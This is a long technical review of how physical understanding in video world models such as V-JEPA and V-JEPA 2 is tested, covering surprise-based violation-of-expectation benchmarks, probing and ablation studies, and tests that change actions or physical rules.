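Large video models learn from ordinary footage with no record of the masses, forces and shapes in it, so researchers can't hold out one property at a time as they do with a simulator. They can instead show a trained model an event that breaks a physical law. In a violation-of-expectation test, the model passes if its prediction error is higher for an impossible event than for a matched possible one. Psychologists developed the method for infants, comparing how long the infants look at each kind of event.

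### Surprise as a prediction error

Most of these tests use some version of the video model V-JEPA. In the test, the model receives the first C frames of a short window and predicts the codes of the next M frames. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking JEPA*, give the formula for the resulting error, which the literature calls surprise:

surprise(t) = ‖g(f(frames t to t + C)) − h(frames t to t + C + M)‖₁

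Here f is the encoder, g is the predictor and h is the target encoder, which processes the whole window. The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. The window then moves forward two frames, and the clip's score is the average over all windows. A pair counts as correct if the impossible clip has the higher score, so random guessing is correct 50% of the time.

The clips have to match because some scenes are harder to predict than others. Leaves moving in the wind could raise the error more than a vanishing ball does. If two clips differ in a single event, the difference in error must come from that event, though not necessarily from the law it breaks. The ball between two walls shows why. The extrapolator, which ignores the walls, would have these errors:

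| Setting | Possible event | Error | Impossible event | Error | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball moving from 0.4 to 0.5 | moves on to 0.6 | 0 | jumps to 0.9 | 0.3 | correct |
| Ball reaching 1, wall there | bounces to 0.9 | 0.2 | passes through to 1.1 | 0 | wrong |
| Ball reaching 1, no wall | moves on to 1.1 | 0 | turns back to 0.9 | 0.2 | correct |

The extrapolator passes the teleportation test because a jump breaks smoothness, but in the wall test it rates the impossible outcome as more plausible than the possible one. A benchmark can expose this by using every outcome twice, once where it is possible and once where it is not. The extrapolator scores 50% on the last two rows combined.

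### V-JEPA on the first IntPhys benchmark

In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) applied the test to V-JEPA and found that its error was sensitive to several physical properties, including object permanence (things still exist when hidden) and the constancy of shapes. As controls, they kept the clips in each pair identical except for the one violation, and they used the encoder and predictor without further training. The original training set contained no benchmark data.

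On the IntPhys benchmark, one version of V-JEPA got 98.3% of pairs right, while VideoMAE v2, which reconstructs hidden pixels, got 59.4%. Garrido and colleagues attribute V-JEPA's success to predicting in a learned latent space. The comparison fits that explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of latent prediction, because the two models also differ in architecture and training data.

*Rethinking JEPA* changes the source of the prediction targets. In V-JEPA, the target encoder is a slowly updated copy of the encoder itself. Li, Huang and colleagues instead trained a target encoder to reconstruct pixels, froze it, and then trained a second encoder and a predictor to predict the frozen encoder's codes. The largest version tested scored 95.8% on IntPhys. So the targets don't have to develop along with the model, and can come from an encoder trained only to reconstruct pixels.

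IntPhys arranges its clips in sets of four, so a preference for one outcome can't explain a score of 98%, but a preference for continuity might. Suppose an object is either present or absent before a screen hides the spot, and either present or absent afterwards. The two clips in which nothing changes are possible, and the other two are impossible. A model needs some memory to tell the two kinds apart, but it doesn't need a law of motion.

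Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod similarly object in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models* that violations such as teleportation also depart from the low-level patterns of natural video, so a high error may have nothing to do with physics.

The same objection applies to the surprise test in *LeWorldModel*. Maes and colleagues compare objects that suddenly change colour with objects that teleport, and conclude that the model reliably detects physically implausible events. Recolouring is a useful control for visual change in general, but not for the break in smooth motion that teleportation causes. The extrapolator would therefore pass this test too.

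### IntPhys 2

Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) built *IntPhys 2*, a harder benchmark, because models had nearly solved the first IntPhys. It has 1,416 videos of realistic scenes, some filmed with a moving camera. In every scene, something hides the object, usually for longer than in earlier benchmarks. In one set of four videos, the wall example from the table above, a silver ball rolls down a path that a brick either blocks or leaves clear, and the ball either changes course or rolls straight on.

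The percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | What it predicts | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | latent codes | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | latent codes | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos (4 billion parameters) | an autoencoder's codes | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAE v2 | pixels | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| People | not applicable | not reported | 96.4 | 92.4 |

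V-JEPA's advantage over pixel prediction disappeared on the main set. V-JEPA 2 did a little better than guessing there. It got 291 of 506 pairs right (57.5%), while guessing typically lands within about 2 points of 50%. But Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run, which inflates the score. They ran the held-out set only once. V-JEPA 2 got 97 of those 172 pairs right (56.4%), and guessing typically varies by almost 4 points on so few pairs.

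A model with physical knowledge could still score poorly on IntPhys 2 if its input no longer includes the frames that showed an object before it disappeared. The videos last about ten seconds, but some of the models take in only 16 frames at a time. Spacing the frames further apart covers more time but makes the motion jerkier.

Training on more video has not solved the problem so far. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained a V-JEPA on 472 hours of footage from cameras worn by three young children, and it scored 50%. A version that Garrido and colleagues had trained on 128 hours of instructional videos scored 54%. V-JEPA 2, trained on about 13,500 times as much video as Garrido's version, scored 52%. All three scores are so close to chance that their order means little, and they can't show that data is unimportant.

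V-JEPA 2's 52% is also 5.5 points below the figure that Bordes and colleagues report for a model of the same name and size. Those 5.5 points make up most of the higher score's apparent advantage over guessing.

### Why GRASP scores disagree

Published results on GRASP, another set of simulated videos, range from well above chance to barely above it. Its violation-of-expectation part has 2,048 pairs covering eight properties. *Rethinking JEPA* quotes earlier scores of 67.0% and 73.0% for two sizes of the original V-JEPA. It also reports new results for V-JEPA 2, retrained on 3.6 million clips instead of the usual 22 million samples, and for the version with a frozen target encoder:

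| Encoder parameters | V-JEPA 2 retrained, IntPhys | V-JEPA 2 retrained, GRASP | Frozen target, IntPhys | Frozen target, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 million | 76.6% | 56.1% | 72.4% | 56.4% |
| 303 million | 96.9% | 53.0% | 90.6% | 53.5% |
| 632 million | 88.5% | 65.1% | 95.8% | 58.0% |

Chance can't explain the difference between 67.0% and 53.0%, since guessing on 2,048 pairs typically varies by only about one point. But different groups measured these scores on different models with different training data, so we can't tell how much each factor contributes. The evaluation method alone may matter a great deal. *Rethinking JEPA* quotes a score of 99.5% on IntPhys for the 4-billion-parameter Cosmos model, while Bordes and colleagues found 85.4%.

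The comparison within a row is cleaner. With the same weights and scoring formula, the retrained model with 303 million parameters was almost perfect on IntPhys but close to chance on GRASP. A likely reason is that IntPhys mostly tests continuity, while GRASP also includes colliding balls and stacked cubes, where the right answer depends on what happens at contact. Larger models also aren't reliably better. In three of the table's four columns, the score drops at some point as model size increases.

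In *Time-JEPA*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the physics directly by fine-tuning V-JEPA 2.1 on videos of driving, robots and people, with an extra loss for estimating recorded quantities such as speed and joint angles. A model fine-tuned on the same videos without that loss reconstructed a car's path with an average error of 3.9 metres. Adding the loss reduced the error to 1.8 metres, but raised the GRASP score only from 55.6% to 57.8%, with one training run for each model. Making physical quantities much easier to read from the encoder evidently does little to improve results on tests of surprise.

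### Reading appearance and possibility from V-JEPA 2

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, test what a model represents and what its error responds to as two separate questions. They first trained linear probes on a frozen V-JEPA 2, using clips from 57 scenes of IntPhys 2. Each clip came in four versions: the original, one with all its hues rotated, a darker one, and one with selected colours changed. One probe had to identify the version and another had to decide whether the event was possible. The probes' accuracy on new scenes was:

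| Input to the probe | Which of four appearances (chance 25%) | Possible or impossible (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 97.7% | 57.9% |
| VideoMAE v2 | 95.3% | 49.2% |
| 100 simple colour and motion statistics | 79.1% | 50.0% |

Hristov and colleagues warn that V-JEPA 2's scores for appearance and physics aren't on the same scale, so the gap between them doesn't by itself show that the model holds far more information about appearance. The most obvious difference is the chance level. Rescaling both scores so that guessing is 0 and perfection is 1 gives 0.97 for appearance and 0.16 for physics, but the tasks still aren't equally hard. The appearance changes affect every frame, and simple colour statistics are enough to identify most of them, whereas a violation of physics may occupy a small part of the picture for a few frames. At the encoder's output, exchanging a possible clip for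 its impossible partner moved the codes by only about 2% of the typical distance between unrelated videos, compared with 8 to 9% for a change of appearance.

The labels also differ in kind, since "darker" is a property of the picture, while "possible" is a relation between the scene and the outcome. In the example of the ball and the brick, neither the brick nor the straight path alone makes a clip impossible, but the two together do. If the encoder represented the brick and the path separately, no weighted sum of the two could classify all four clips correctly, so a linear probe can succeed only if the encoder has already combined them. The 57.9% is therefore modest evidence that V-JEPA 2 does some of this combining. On the original clips alone, the figure falls to 54.8%, which is not clearly better than the 51.8% for the simple statistics.

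### A sphere above a platform

Hristov and colleagues then tested the prediction error itself with a design like the wall example. A sphere falls towards a platform that is either solid or has an opening, and then either stops at the platform's height or keeps falling. V-JEPA 2 received the first second of each four-second clip, before the sphere reaches the platform. The scene had 256 versions, with different sizes, positions, cameras and colours.

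| Platform | Possible outcome | Impossible outcome | Impossible minus possible error | Accuracy with one threshold for all clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid | stops | falls through | −0.0067 | 27.1% |
| Open | falls through | stops in mid-air | +0.0069 | 80.7% |

With the solid platform, the error was higher for the ordinary event than for the impossible one. The threshold in the last column, which came from 24 other versions of the scene, marked 69% of all lawful clips as violations, including every lawful stop on the solid platform. The average accuracy of 53.9% combines opposite results from the two settings, so it is not evidence of a weak ability to detect violations.

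A stopped sphere might be harder to predict than a falling one for reasons unrelated to physics. Comparing the two settings controls for this, because the outcomes are the same in both. If the error depended on the support, stopping should have raised the error less where something could hold the sphere up. Compared with falling, stopping raised the error by 0.0067 on the solid platform and by 0.0069 over the opening, so the support made almost no difference. When the whole clip had a different hue, the increase was slightly larger on the platform (0.0078) than over the opening (0.0075), the opposite of what would be expected if the error depended on the support.

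The pattern matches that of the extrapolator in the wall example, because the extrapolator's error also depends only on the motion. This doesn't prove that V-JEPA 2 extrapolates. The encoder may represent the platform well even if the predictor doesn't use that information, and the test covers only one kind of scene.

### Frozen frames and changed colours

A video of a still picture breaks no law of physics and should be the easiest kind to predict. Hristov and colleagues took clips of colliding objects, dominoes and pushed water from a benchmark called Physion++ and replaced all the frames in a 16-frame window with a single repeated frame. This usually raised the prediction error of a smaller V-JEPA 2 model. On average across the videos, about 84% of the original windows had an error no higher than that of their frozen versions. A lasting change of colour slightly lowered the error.

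These scores come from a variant of the test in which the encoder processes all 16 frames before the predictor receives part of its output, so information from the target can leak into the context. The scores show that surprise measured this way depends on more than physical plausibility, but they don't establish that motion itself lowers the error, because frozen clips may just be rare in the training data.

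Colour also affects models that plan with actions. In PushT, where a blue agent pushes a grey block, Hristov and colleagues gave LeWorldModel the wrong action and, separately, changed the hue of the target image enough to alter the pixels about as much as the wrong action did. Both changes raised the error, but the hue change raised it more. For DINO-WM, the hue change added 0.050 to the error and the reversed action added 0.003.

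Painting the block in the agent's blue gave LeWorldModel an error 0.49 higher than painting it orange, even though the two changes affected almost the same number of pixels by the same amount. Only the target image had changed, so the prediction was identical in both cases and the whole difference came from how the encoder represents colours. For comparison, reversing the action at full strength in another set of episodes raised the error by 0.38.

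Not every response to colour is a mistake, since objects don't normally change colour on their own and IntPhys 2 treats such a change as a violation. Painting the block for the whole clip removed the sudden change and reduced the difference between blue and orange to 0.11. The remaining sensitivity may be useful, because colour also shows which object is the agent in PushT. A high error from LeWorldModel therefore doesn't by itself indicate a physical violation.

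### Where motion becomes readable

Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, searched V-JEPA 2 layer by layer for physical information. On the original IntPhys, probes of the early layers barely distinguished possible clips from impossible ones. About a third of the way through the network, accuracy jumped to between 85% and 95%. The jump occurred at the same relative depth in all three sizes of the model. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers and then declined towards the output, where surprise is measured. A model may therefore hold information about a violation that its prediction error hardly reflects.

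Joseph and colleagues also made simple videos of one ball with known motion. The ball's speed and the size of its acceleration were readable from the earliest layers, while its direction became readable only about a third of the way through the network. Acceleration didn't appear later than velocity, although one would expect it to if the network calculated acceleration from velocity.

In a control with shuffled frames, probes trained to distinguish shuffled videos from normal ones improved at the same depth as the jump, while probes for counting objects or recognising everyday actions did not. Shuffling makes motion incoherent without breaking any particular physical law. Joseph and colleagues call this part of the network the "Physics Emergence Zone", but the results would look much the same if these layers detected whether successive frames fit together. The violations in IntPhys, such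 as a cube turning into a cone, also break continuity.

They then suppressed the attention that these layers pay to nearby positions and moments:

| Attention suppressed | Direction of motion (R²) | Possible or impossible | Classifying photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Nearby moments | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Closest positions and moments together | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

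Accuracy on photographs hardly changed, so the damage was fairly specific to video. In the second row, direction was still readable but the judgement of possibility had fallen almost to chance, so information about direction is evidently not enough for that judgement.

The probes for direction and for possibility also relied on almost separate parts of the latent space, with an overlap of 7% to 13%. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the model has no shared variable like the stored velocity a physics engine uses in every calculation. That conclusion goes too far. Whether a path is possible depends on both the direction and the obstacle, and a network could work this out from a shared velocity but store the answer in a different part of the latent space.

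### Removing the direction of motion

*Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents* tests whether V-JEPA 2 uses the direction of motion by removing that information from the model's latent space. The experiment used 400 artificial clips with eight directions of motion. By the seventh of the encoder's 24 layers, a probe could identify the direction every time. Removing the part of the latent space that carried the direction of motion had 43 times the effect of removing random directions in that space. The ratio was 54 in a larger V-JEPA 2 and 5.3 on real videos.

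A ratio of 43 shows that this part of the latent space matters far more than most others, but it also took up 57% of the dimensions. This is consistent with Joseph and colleagues' attempts to alter the direction that a probe reads. Changing the activations along a single axis left the reading more than 80 degrees off target, while changing them along all the relevant axes brought it to within half a degree. The change in the probe's reading does not show that the model predicted a different future.

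A network can depend heavily on the direction of motion without containing a law of motion. Removing the last displacement would ruin the extrapolator's predictions for the ball and hurt the true rebound rule's just as badly, because both depend on which way the ball is going. The ablation shows only that the network uses this variable.

They differ in how the direction changes. A more telling experiment would alter the encoded direction so that the ball heads for a wall, then check whether the predicted ball bounces. It would also have to remove the wall and check that the bounce disappears. None of the V-JEPA 2 experiments described here does this.

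### Probing a video generator

If latent prediction were what teaches a model physics, probes should find less of it in models trained in other ways. In June 2026, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, compared V-JEPA and VideoMAE with LTX-Video, a diffusion model that generates videos from text. They trained linear probes on averaged activations and also attentive probes, which can compare different moments of a clip. The second benchmark, MVP, consists of pairs of similar clips of which one is plausible:

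| Model | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, attentive | MVP, linear | MVP, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4% | 64.7% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6% | 66.0% | 47.9% | 94.4% |
| VideoMAE | 31.4% | 73.9% | 35.8% | 91.9% |
| LTX-Video | 49.7% | 48.4% | 50.2% | 83.0% |
| Guessing | 17% | 17% | 25% | 25% |

The IntPhys 2 scores are lower than those of Bordes and colleagues, but they follow a stricter rule. A set of four clips counts as correct only if both possible clips receive higher plausibility scores than both impossible ones. Of the 24 ways to rank four clips, 4 satisfy this rule, so guessing succeeds one time in six. On MVP, a pair counts as correct only if the model is right about both clips.

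With linear probes, the diffusion model, LTX-Video, did slightly better than every version of V-JEPA on both benchmarks. Its lead over the original V-JEPA on IntPhys 2 was only 1.3 points, which is less than one of the 51 sets of four in the test set. On MVP, which has 989 test pairs, it led V-JEPA 2 by 2.3 points. Punzo and colleagues also had more chances to find a good result for LTX-Video, because they tried ten noise levels at each of four depths, but only the four depths for the other models. With attentive probes, LTX-Video came last on both benchmarks.

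These results give little support for a simple ranking of training methods. VideoMAE, which reconstructs pixels, had the best score with an attentive probe on IntPhys 2, which counts against the idea that only latent prediction makes physical information available. However, that score has an uncertainty of several points, and because the probe can compare moments in a video, it may compute some of the physical information itself.

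The MVP results also show that a trained probe can score much higher than a test based on surprise, or prediction error. An attentive probe got 95% of MVP pairs right, while V-JEPA models scored between 53% and 73% by prediction error on GRASP, the source of more than 40% of those pairs. But the probe learned from almost 3,000 labelled pairs from the same few simulators, so it may partly have learned what violations look like in those simulators.

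The diffusion result has a more basic limitation as evidence about world models. A plausibility probe sees the whole clip, including the outcome, and only has to label it, while a planner has to predict the outcome from the present scene and a proposed action. Punzo and colleagues limit their claims to physical plausibility, noting that neither benchmark requires exact dynamics or reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. A video generator could represent that a cup falls when nothing supports it and still be unable to predict which of two pushes would knock it off the table. The same limitation applies to the V-JEPA models in these tests, which receive no actions. The version of V-JEPA 2 trained on robot actions needs to be tested separately.

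## Tests that change the action or the rule

The most direct test of whether a model has learned causal structure is to run it twice from the same state, changing only the action or only the rule that governs the motion. Any difference between the true outcomes is then an effect of that change, and a model that has learned the cause should predict the same difference. The surprise tests on V-JEPA did not measure whether it predicts such differences.

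Suppose a puck slides without friction at 1 m/s towards a fixed block one metre away. A bouncy puck rebounds at 90% of its speed, so three seconds after the start it is 1.8 metres from the block. A dull puck rebounds at 30% and is 0.6 metres away. If 16 of every 17 pucks in the training data are bouncy, a model that always predicts 1.8 metres is right 94% of the time. But if a test changes the rebound from 90% to 30%, the true distance falls by 1.2 metres and the model still predicts 1.8 metres.

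For drag in PokeWorld, Tan and colleagues used the ratio of the predicted difference to the true one, which would be 0 for this model. Errors common to both predictions cancel out when subtracted, so a model could get the difference right and both positions wrong. The test therefore also needs an ordinary error score.

The true outcomes also have to differ visibly, which they often did not in Subramanian's soft-object simulations. And the model needs information about what has changed. Its input includes the action, but it has to infer the rule from data it has been given.

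### Two futures from one starting state

In *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence*, Xiao, Bao and colleagues (2026) supply that information with a calibration video. In their benchmark, TailWorld, a disc hits a movable pillar, or in three dimensions a sphere hits a cylinder. The rules differ in how bouncy the collision is and in the ratio of the masses, neither of which affects the motion before contact. The objects look the same under every rule.

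The model sees half a second of free motion and has to predict the next five seconds. Each starting state has two reference futures, one under the rule in the calibration video and one under a rule that was common in training. The opening half second is identical in both, so only the calibration video shows which future is right. The objects in that video start from different positions and velocities, so the model can't get the answer by replaying it.

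In training, the rare rules always made up 5% of the samples, while the common ones made up 5%, 20% or 80%. A model therefore saw about as many rare examples in each case, and a growing preference for the common rule could not come from having fewer of them. The benchmark has several other controls:

- Calibration videos come in two lengths, one ending 0.6 seconds after the first collision and one lasting the full six seconds.
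- Each rule has two different calibration videos, which should lead to the same prediction.
- In some scenes the two rules produce almost the same future, so switching the video should change little.
- Every test pairs a rule with a starting state that never occurred together in training, although each occurred separately.

Xiao and colleagues compared their own method, Rule Inference for Transfer (RIFT), with five earlier methods for adapting to new dynamics and two large video generators. When they kept the starting state and switched only the calibration video, RIFT's prediction moved in the right direction in every valid sample. None of the earlier methods came close to it both in direction and in how much the correct video reduced the error. The average position errors, in metres, were:

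| Method | Two dimensions | Three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| RIFT | 0.090 | 0.099 |
| MaNGO | 0.177 | 0.208 |
| CoPhyNet | 0.190 | 0.202 |
| GEPS | 0.220 | 0.192 |
| CoDA | 0.261 | 0.193 |
| NCF | 0.299 | 0.177 |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 (video generator) | 0.438 | 0.587 |
| Wan2.2 (video generator) | 0.469 | 0.686 |

The paper's title claims more than these errors show, since a prediction can be wrong without being close to what the common rule would produce. The clearest case of the bias is an example in which the true motion followed a rare rule, but MaNGO's prediction after the collision stayed closer to the common one. In the same example, Cosmos simply got the collision wrong. Xiao and colleagues used the video generators without training them on TailWorld, so the frequencies of TailWorld's rules can't explain the generators' errors.

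### How much evidence a rare rule needs

RIFT starts from the naive extrapolator and adds two corrections:

p(t+1) = 2p(t) − p(t−1) + b(s) + A(s)z

Here p holds the positions of all the objects and s is their recent motion. A trained network computes b and A from s, so both change as the objects move. The vector z represents the rule and stays the same throughout an environment. All the positions in the calibration video are known, so each step gives linear equations for z. RIFT solves them together, then keeps z fixed while it predicts from the new starting state.

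A short video may not determine z completely. RIFT therefore also has a reference vector for each training environment, and it picks the environment e with the lowest value of:

E(e) − τ log n(e)

E(e) measures how badly the reference explains the video, including how far RIFT has to adjust it. n(e) is the number of training examples from that environment, and τ sets how much this number counts. If a common rule has 16 times as many examples as a rare one and τ is 1, the rare rule is chosen only if its E is lower by more than log 16, or about 2.8. If τ is 0, the number of examples has no effect.

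Preferring the common rule is therefore reasonable when the video is ambiguous, because that rule is more likely to be correct. A model is biased if it still prefers the common rule after the evidence for the other rule outweighs the difference in frequency. The benchmark varies the length of the video to detect this bias.

RIFT's advantage seems to come from using the evidence in the calibration video. Without a video, it had higher errors than the methods it was compared with, but a short one was enough to put it ahead. In an ablation of its parts, removing the step that adjusts z to the video hurt performance the most.

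But RIFT has help that a general world model lacks. It is designed for cases where one fixed rule governs both the calibration and test videos, and a separate network had already extracted the objects' positions, which the five earlier methods also received. RIFT also had the lowest error on two sets of real pendulum recordings, where the calibration and test videos again had the same physical settings.

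### A new rule that the model never sees

In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, Ghosh (2026) changed a rule without showing the models any examples of the new one. The models had learned to predict two agents in a grid of rooms, where the agents have to open a red door and then a blue one. In a variant called Wrap Two-Door, the rooms and doors are unchanged, but an agent that steps into a wall reappears on the opposite side of the same room.

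The frozen models' average error was about 1.0 times their error in the original environment. It usually rose more in layouts that rotated, mirrored or stretched the rooms. Ghosh calls Wrap Two-Door the decisive control because it suggests that the failures elsewhere came from unfamiliar coordinates rather than a fragile model of the dynamics.

The average is flat because the new rule affects few steps, so it does not show that the models predict those steps correctly. The models had no information about the new rule, and even a perfect model of the old rule would be wrong every time an agent wrapped around. In a room of four by four cells, an agent with a random position and direction faces a wall a quarter of the time, and "forward" is one of seven possible actions. If the agent acts at random, the new rule affects only one step in 28.

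For several models, the error for position alone did rise by 10% to 20%. Ghosh warns elsewhere in the paper that such ratios can hide a change affecting only a few cells. Scoring only the steps into walls would have shown the effect directly. But every frozen model should fail that test, so we could not tell from a failure whether the model had learned the old rule as a cause.

Another variant gives better evidence about causal structure. It keeps the rooms but leaves the blue door open and the red one closed, which can't happen when agents open them in the required order. None of the models predicted the doors correctly. But a model that used an estimated causal graph to weaken irrelevant inputs predicted the agents' own states with an error of 0.03, compared with 2.37 for a similar network without the graph. The graph evidently kept errors in predicting the doors from spreading to the agents.

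### Random actions and better graphs

Ghosh's main experiment varied how often the agents in the training data acted at random instead of following an expert. More randomness cut the models' errors on actions chosen by a hostile policy by up to a factor of 100. This agrees with the theoretical result that actions need to vary within the same state.

More randomness also made it easier to recover the true causal graph from the data, so it was a common cause of better graphs and better predictions. This explains why, across 1,240 trained models, those with more accurate graphs tended to predict better under the hostile policy, with a typical correlation of 0.59 between the two errors. Among models trained with the same amount of randomness, the correlation was −0.01. The network that never received a graph also tended to predict better when the graph recovered from the same data was more accurate,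 with a correlation of 0.69.

The benefit did not clearly extend to rearranged rooms. As randomness increased, the median ratio of new-layout error to old-layout error rose from 1.9 to 5.3. Ghosh concludes that exploration helps only within the layout where it takes place. But the ratio can also rise because the old-layout error has shrunk, and for one model that error fell from 1.04 to 0.05.

### Latent rollout consistency

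When the action changes instead of the rule, the model doesn't need a calibration video. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider test whether a world model predicts the results of actions that its own agent did not choose. They recorded 1,000 episodes in which a random process picked the actions, gave each model the start of every episode and had it roll forward with the recorded actions. Their measure, latent rollout consistency (LRC), compares each predicted latent state with the encoding of what really happened. It is equivalent to:

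LRC(H) = 1 − Σ‖z(H) − ẑ(H)‖² / Σ‖z(H) − z̄(H)‖²

The sums run over episodes. After H steps, z is the encoder's output for the real observations, ẑ is the rollout's prediction and z̄ is the average of z over all episodes. A perfect model scores 100%, a model that always predicts the average scores 0%, and a worse model scores below 0%.

They applied it to DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three simple tasks. In Pendulum, the agent swings a pole upright. In CartPole, it moves a cart to swing the pole upright, and in Reacher, it brings the tip of a two-joint arm to a target. They trained each model separately on images and on the simulator's true state, with four runs per setting.

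DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards despite poor rollouts. In one version of CartPole, TD-MPC2 received a single image and the true velocities. It earned 865 points, nearly as many as with the full state (878), but its LRC fell from 79.5% after ten steps to 5.0% after thirty. Both models learn from rewards, so the networks that choose or evaluate actions may make up for errors in the predicted dynamics.

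LeWorldModel showed the opposite pattern. Given images, it had an LRC of 96.7% on CartPole after ten steps but earned only 151 points, compared with 757 when given the true state. It has no learned controller, so a planner has to rely on its predictions, and swinging up the pole takes much longer than ten steps.

The models' scores are not strictly comparable, because each model's error is measured in its own latent space. LeWorldModel also had an advantage, since half of its training episodes came from the same random process as the test, while the other two models trained on data they had collected themselves.

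### Missing velocity and tangled coordinates

Rollouts from images went wrong faster than rollouts from the true state, apparently because models trained on images represented velocity less accurately. For positions and angles, the probes' errors were mostly between 0% and 7% of those of a control trained on shuffled labels. For velocities, they were between 3% and 22%, and were clearly higher for models trained on images than for those trained on the state.

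To isolate the effect of missing velocity, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained new CartPole models that received the true velocities along with the images. During a rollout, the models had to predict the velocities themselves. The LRC after ten steps was:

| Model | Images | Images and true velocities | True state |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 63.8% | 37.9% | 95.2% |
| TD-MPC2 | 29.6% | 80.8% | 97.4% |
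| LeWorldModel | 96.7% | 99.6% | 100.0% |

Missing velocity explains most of TD-MPC2's deficit at this horizon. DreamerV3 got worse, possibly because its encoder received the velocities but the part that predicts ahead did not. LeWorldModel's reward rose only from 151 to 178.

A model can score well on LRC by predicting a latent state that leaves out a variable the dynamics depend on. In a control with one image instead of three, probes could no longer recover any velocity from LeWorldModel, with errors of about 130% of the shuffled control, but its LRC after ten steps was still 79.4%. Collapse is the extreme case of this problem, which is why Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider combine LRC with probes.

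A second ablation keeps all the information but makes it harder to read. It replaces the images with the five numbers of the true CartPole state, scrambled reversibly by a fixed network of up to three layers. LeWorldModel solved the task with no scrambling or one layer. With two or three layers, its LRC and reward fell and it failed. Since the input still contained all the information, the difficulty must lie in learning useful coordinates and their dynamics from scrambled input.

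Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also tested LRC with a planner that used the true simulator. When they added noise to the simulator's predictions, the reward and LRC fell together while probe accuracy on the latent state stayed perfect, so probes alone would not have detected the fault. When they added the noise to the encoder instead, LRC could collapse while the reward stayed high. A low LRC therefore indicates a problem in the rollout, but not whether it comes from the encoder or the predictor, or how much it will reduce performance on a given task.

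### Familiar states and actions in new combinations

Recordings of skilled behaviour leave out some combinations of position and movement, even when they cover every position and every movement. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Push-T, in which an agent approaches a block and pushes it, and a variant, Avoid-T, in which the agent has to go around the block. Avoid-T requires only positions and movements that occur in the training data, but the recordings rarely show the agent far from the block and moving away from it. As with the controller whose action always follows from the state, a network can fit such recordings without using the action.

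*AnyGoal* contains eight variants of four common tasks. Statistical checks confirm that each variant's states and actions are familiar on their own, and another measure shows how far their combinations differ from the training data. Nam and colleagues trained five world models on images from the original tasks and tested them on the variants. They also trained three predictors on the true state to separate problems of vision from problems of dynamics.

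With the true state, planning worked at least as well as before in variants where the agent moves through free space. It got worse in every variant involving contact with objects, and prediction error in those variants often rose by a factor of ten to a thousand. So part of the failure lies in the dynamics and would remain even with perfect vision.

Locality helps explain the difference. In free space, an agent's next position depends only on its current position and its action, wherever the block is. A combination of agent position, block position and action can therefore be new even though every input that affects the agent's movement is familiar. During contact, the outcome depends jointly on both objects' positions and the direction of the push, and the recordings may not contain that combination. Nam and colleagues prove that a correctly learned mechanism carries over to new scenes if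 its own inputs stay within the range of the training data.

Models that worked from images lost more performance, since a new combination of objects can also produce an unfamiliar picture. In a variant of TwoRoom, only the agent's position changes and every position is familiar, so unfamiliar pictures were not the cause. The models predicted the new routes more accurately than the original ones, yet planning got worse when it used images, though not when it used the true state. This is probably because distances in the learned latent space are a poor guide to which states are close to the goal.

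### Does the prediction respond to the action?

To look for the shortcut directly, Nam and colleagues kept the state fixed and replaced the recorded action a with a set of alternatives a′:

S(s) = average over a′ of ‖φ(s, a) − φ(s, a′)‖

Here φ is the model's internal representation of the state and action. In all four environments, S tended to be lower where the experts' behaviour was most uniform, such as where an agent in Push-T heads for the block. Unlike shuffling the actions, this test measures the response at each state, so it shows where the model has stopped responding to actions.

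A low S is sometimes correct, as the paper acknowledges. If an arm is pressed against a wall, several commands may have the same result. Dividing the predicted change by the true change, as in the puck example, would separate these cases from real insensitivity.

The response also has to affect the right object. The V-JEPA 2 paper reports a comparison of this kind, using the version of the model trained on robot actions. The model was given the same arm movements twice, once with the gripper closed on a cup and once with it open. In images decoded from the predictions, the cup moved with the closed gripper and stayed behind when the gripper was open.

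This is the right pattern, and a model that ignored the gripper command could not produce it. But it is a single visual example, and robot recordings often show closed grippers carrying objects and open ones leaving them behind. The model could have learned that association without learning that carrying requires contact. Closing the gripper next to the cup, instead of around it, would distinguish these two possibilities.

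### Hiding an object during training

In *Causal-JEPA*, Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) try to design a training objective that teaches a model how objects interact. A frozen encoder first divides each video frame into "slots", each meant to describe one object. Training then masks the recent history of some objects, except for a first frame that identifies them. The model must infer what those objects did from the other objects, and also predict the future of every object. Without the masking, it could often predict an object's motion just by continuing that object's own path.

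They tested the model on CLEVRER, a set of videos of colliding objects with questions about them. Some of the questions are counterfactual, for example asking what would have happened without one of the objects. The table shows the percentage of counterfactual questions answered correctly with two different slot encoders:

| Objects hidden in training | VideoSAUR encoder | SAVi encoder |
|---|---|---|
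| 0 | 47.7% | 41.1% |
| 1 | 49.7% | 43.1% |
| 2 | 50.3% | 60.2% |
| 3 | 63.6% | 43.8% |
| 4 | 68.8% | 34.1% |

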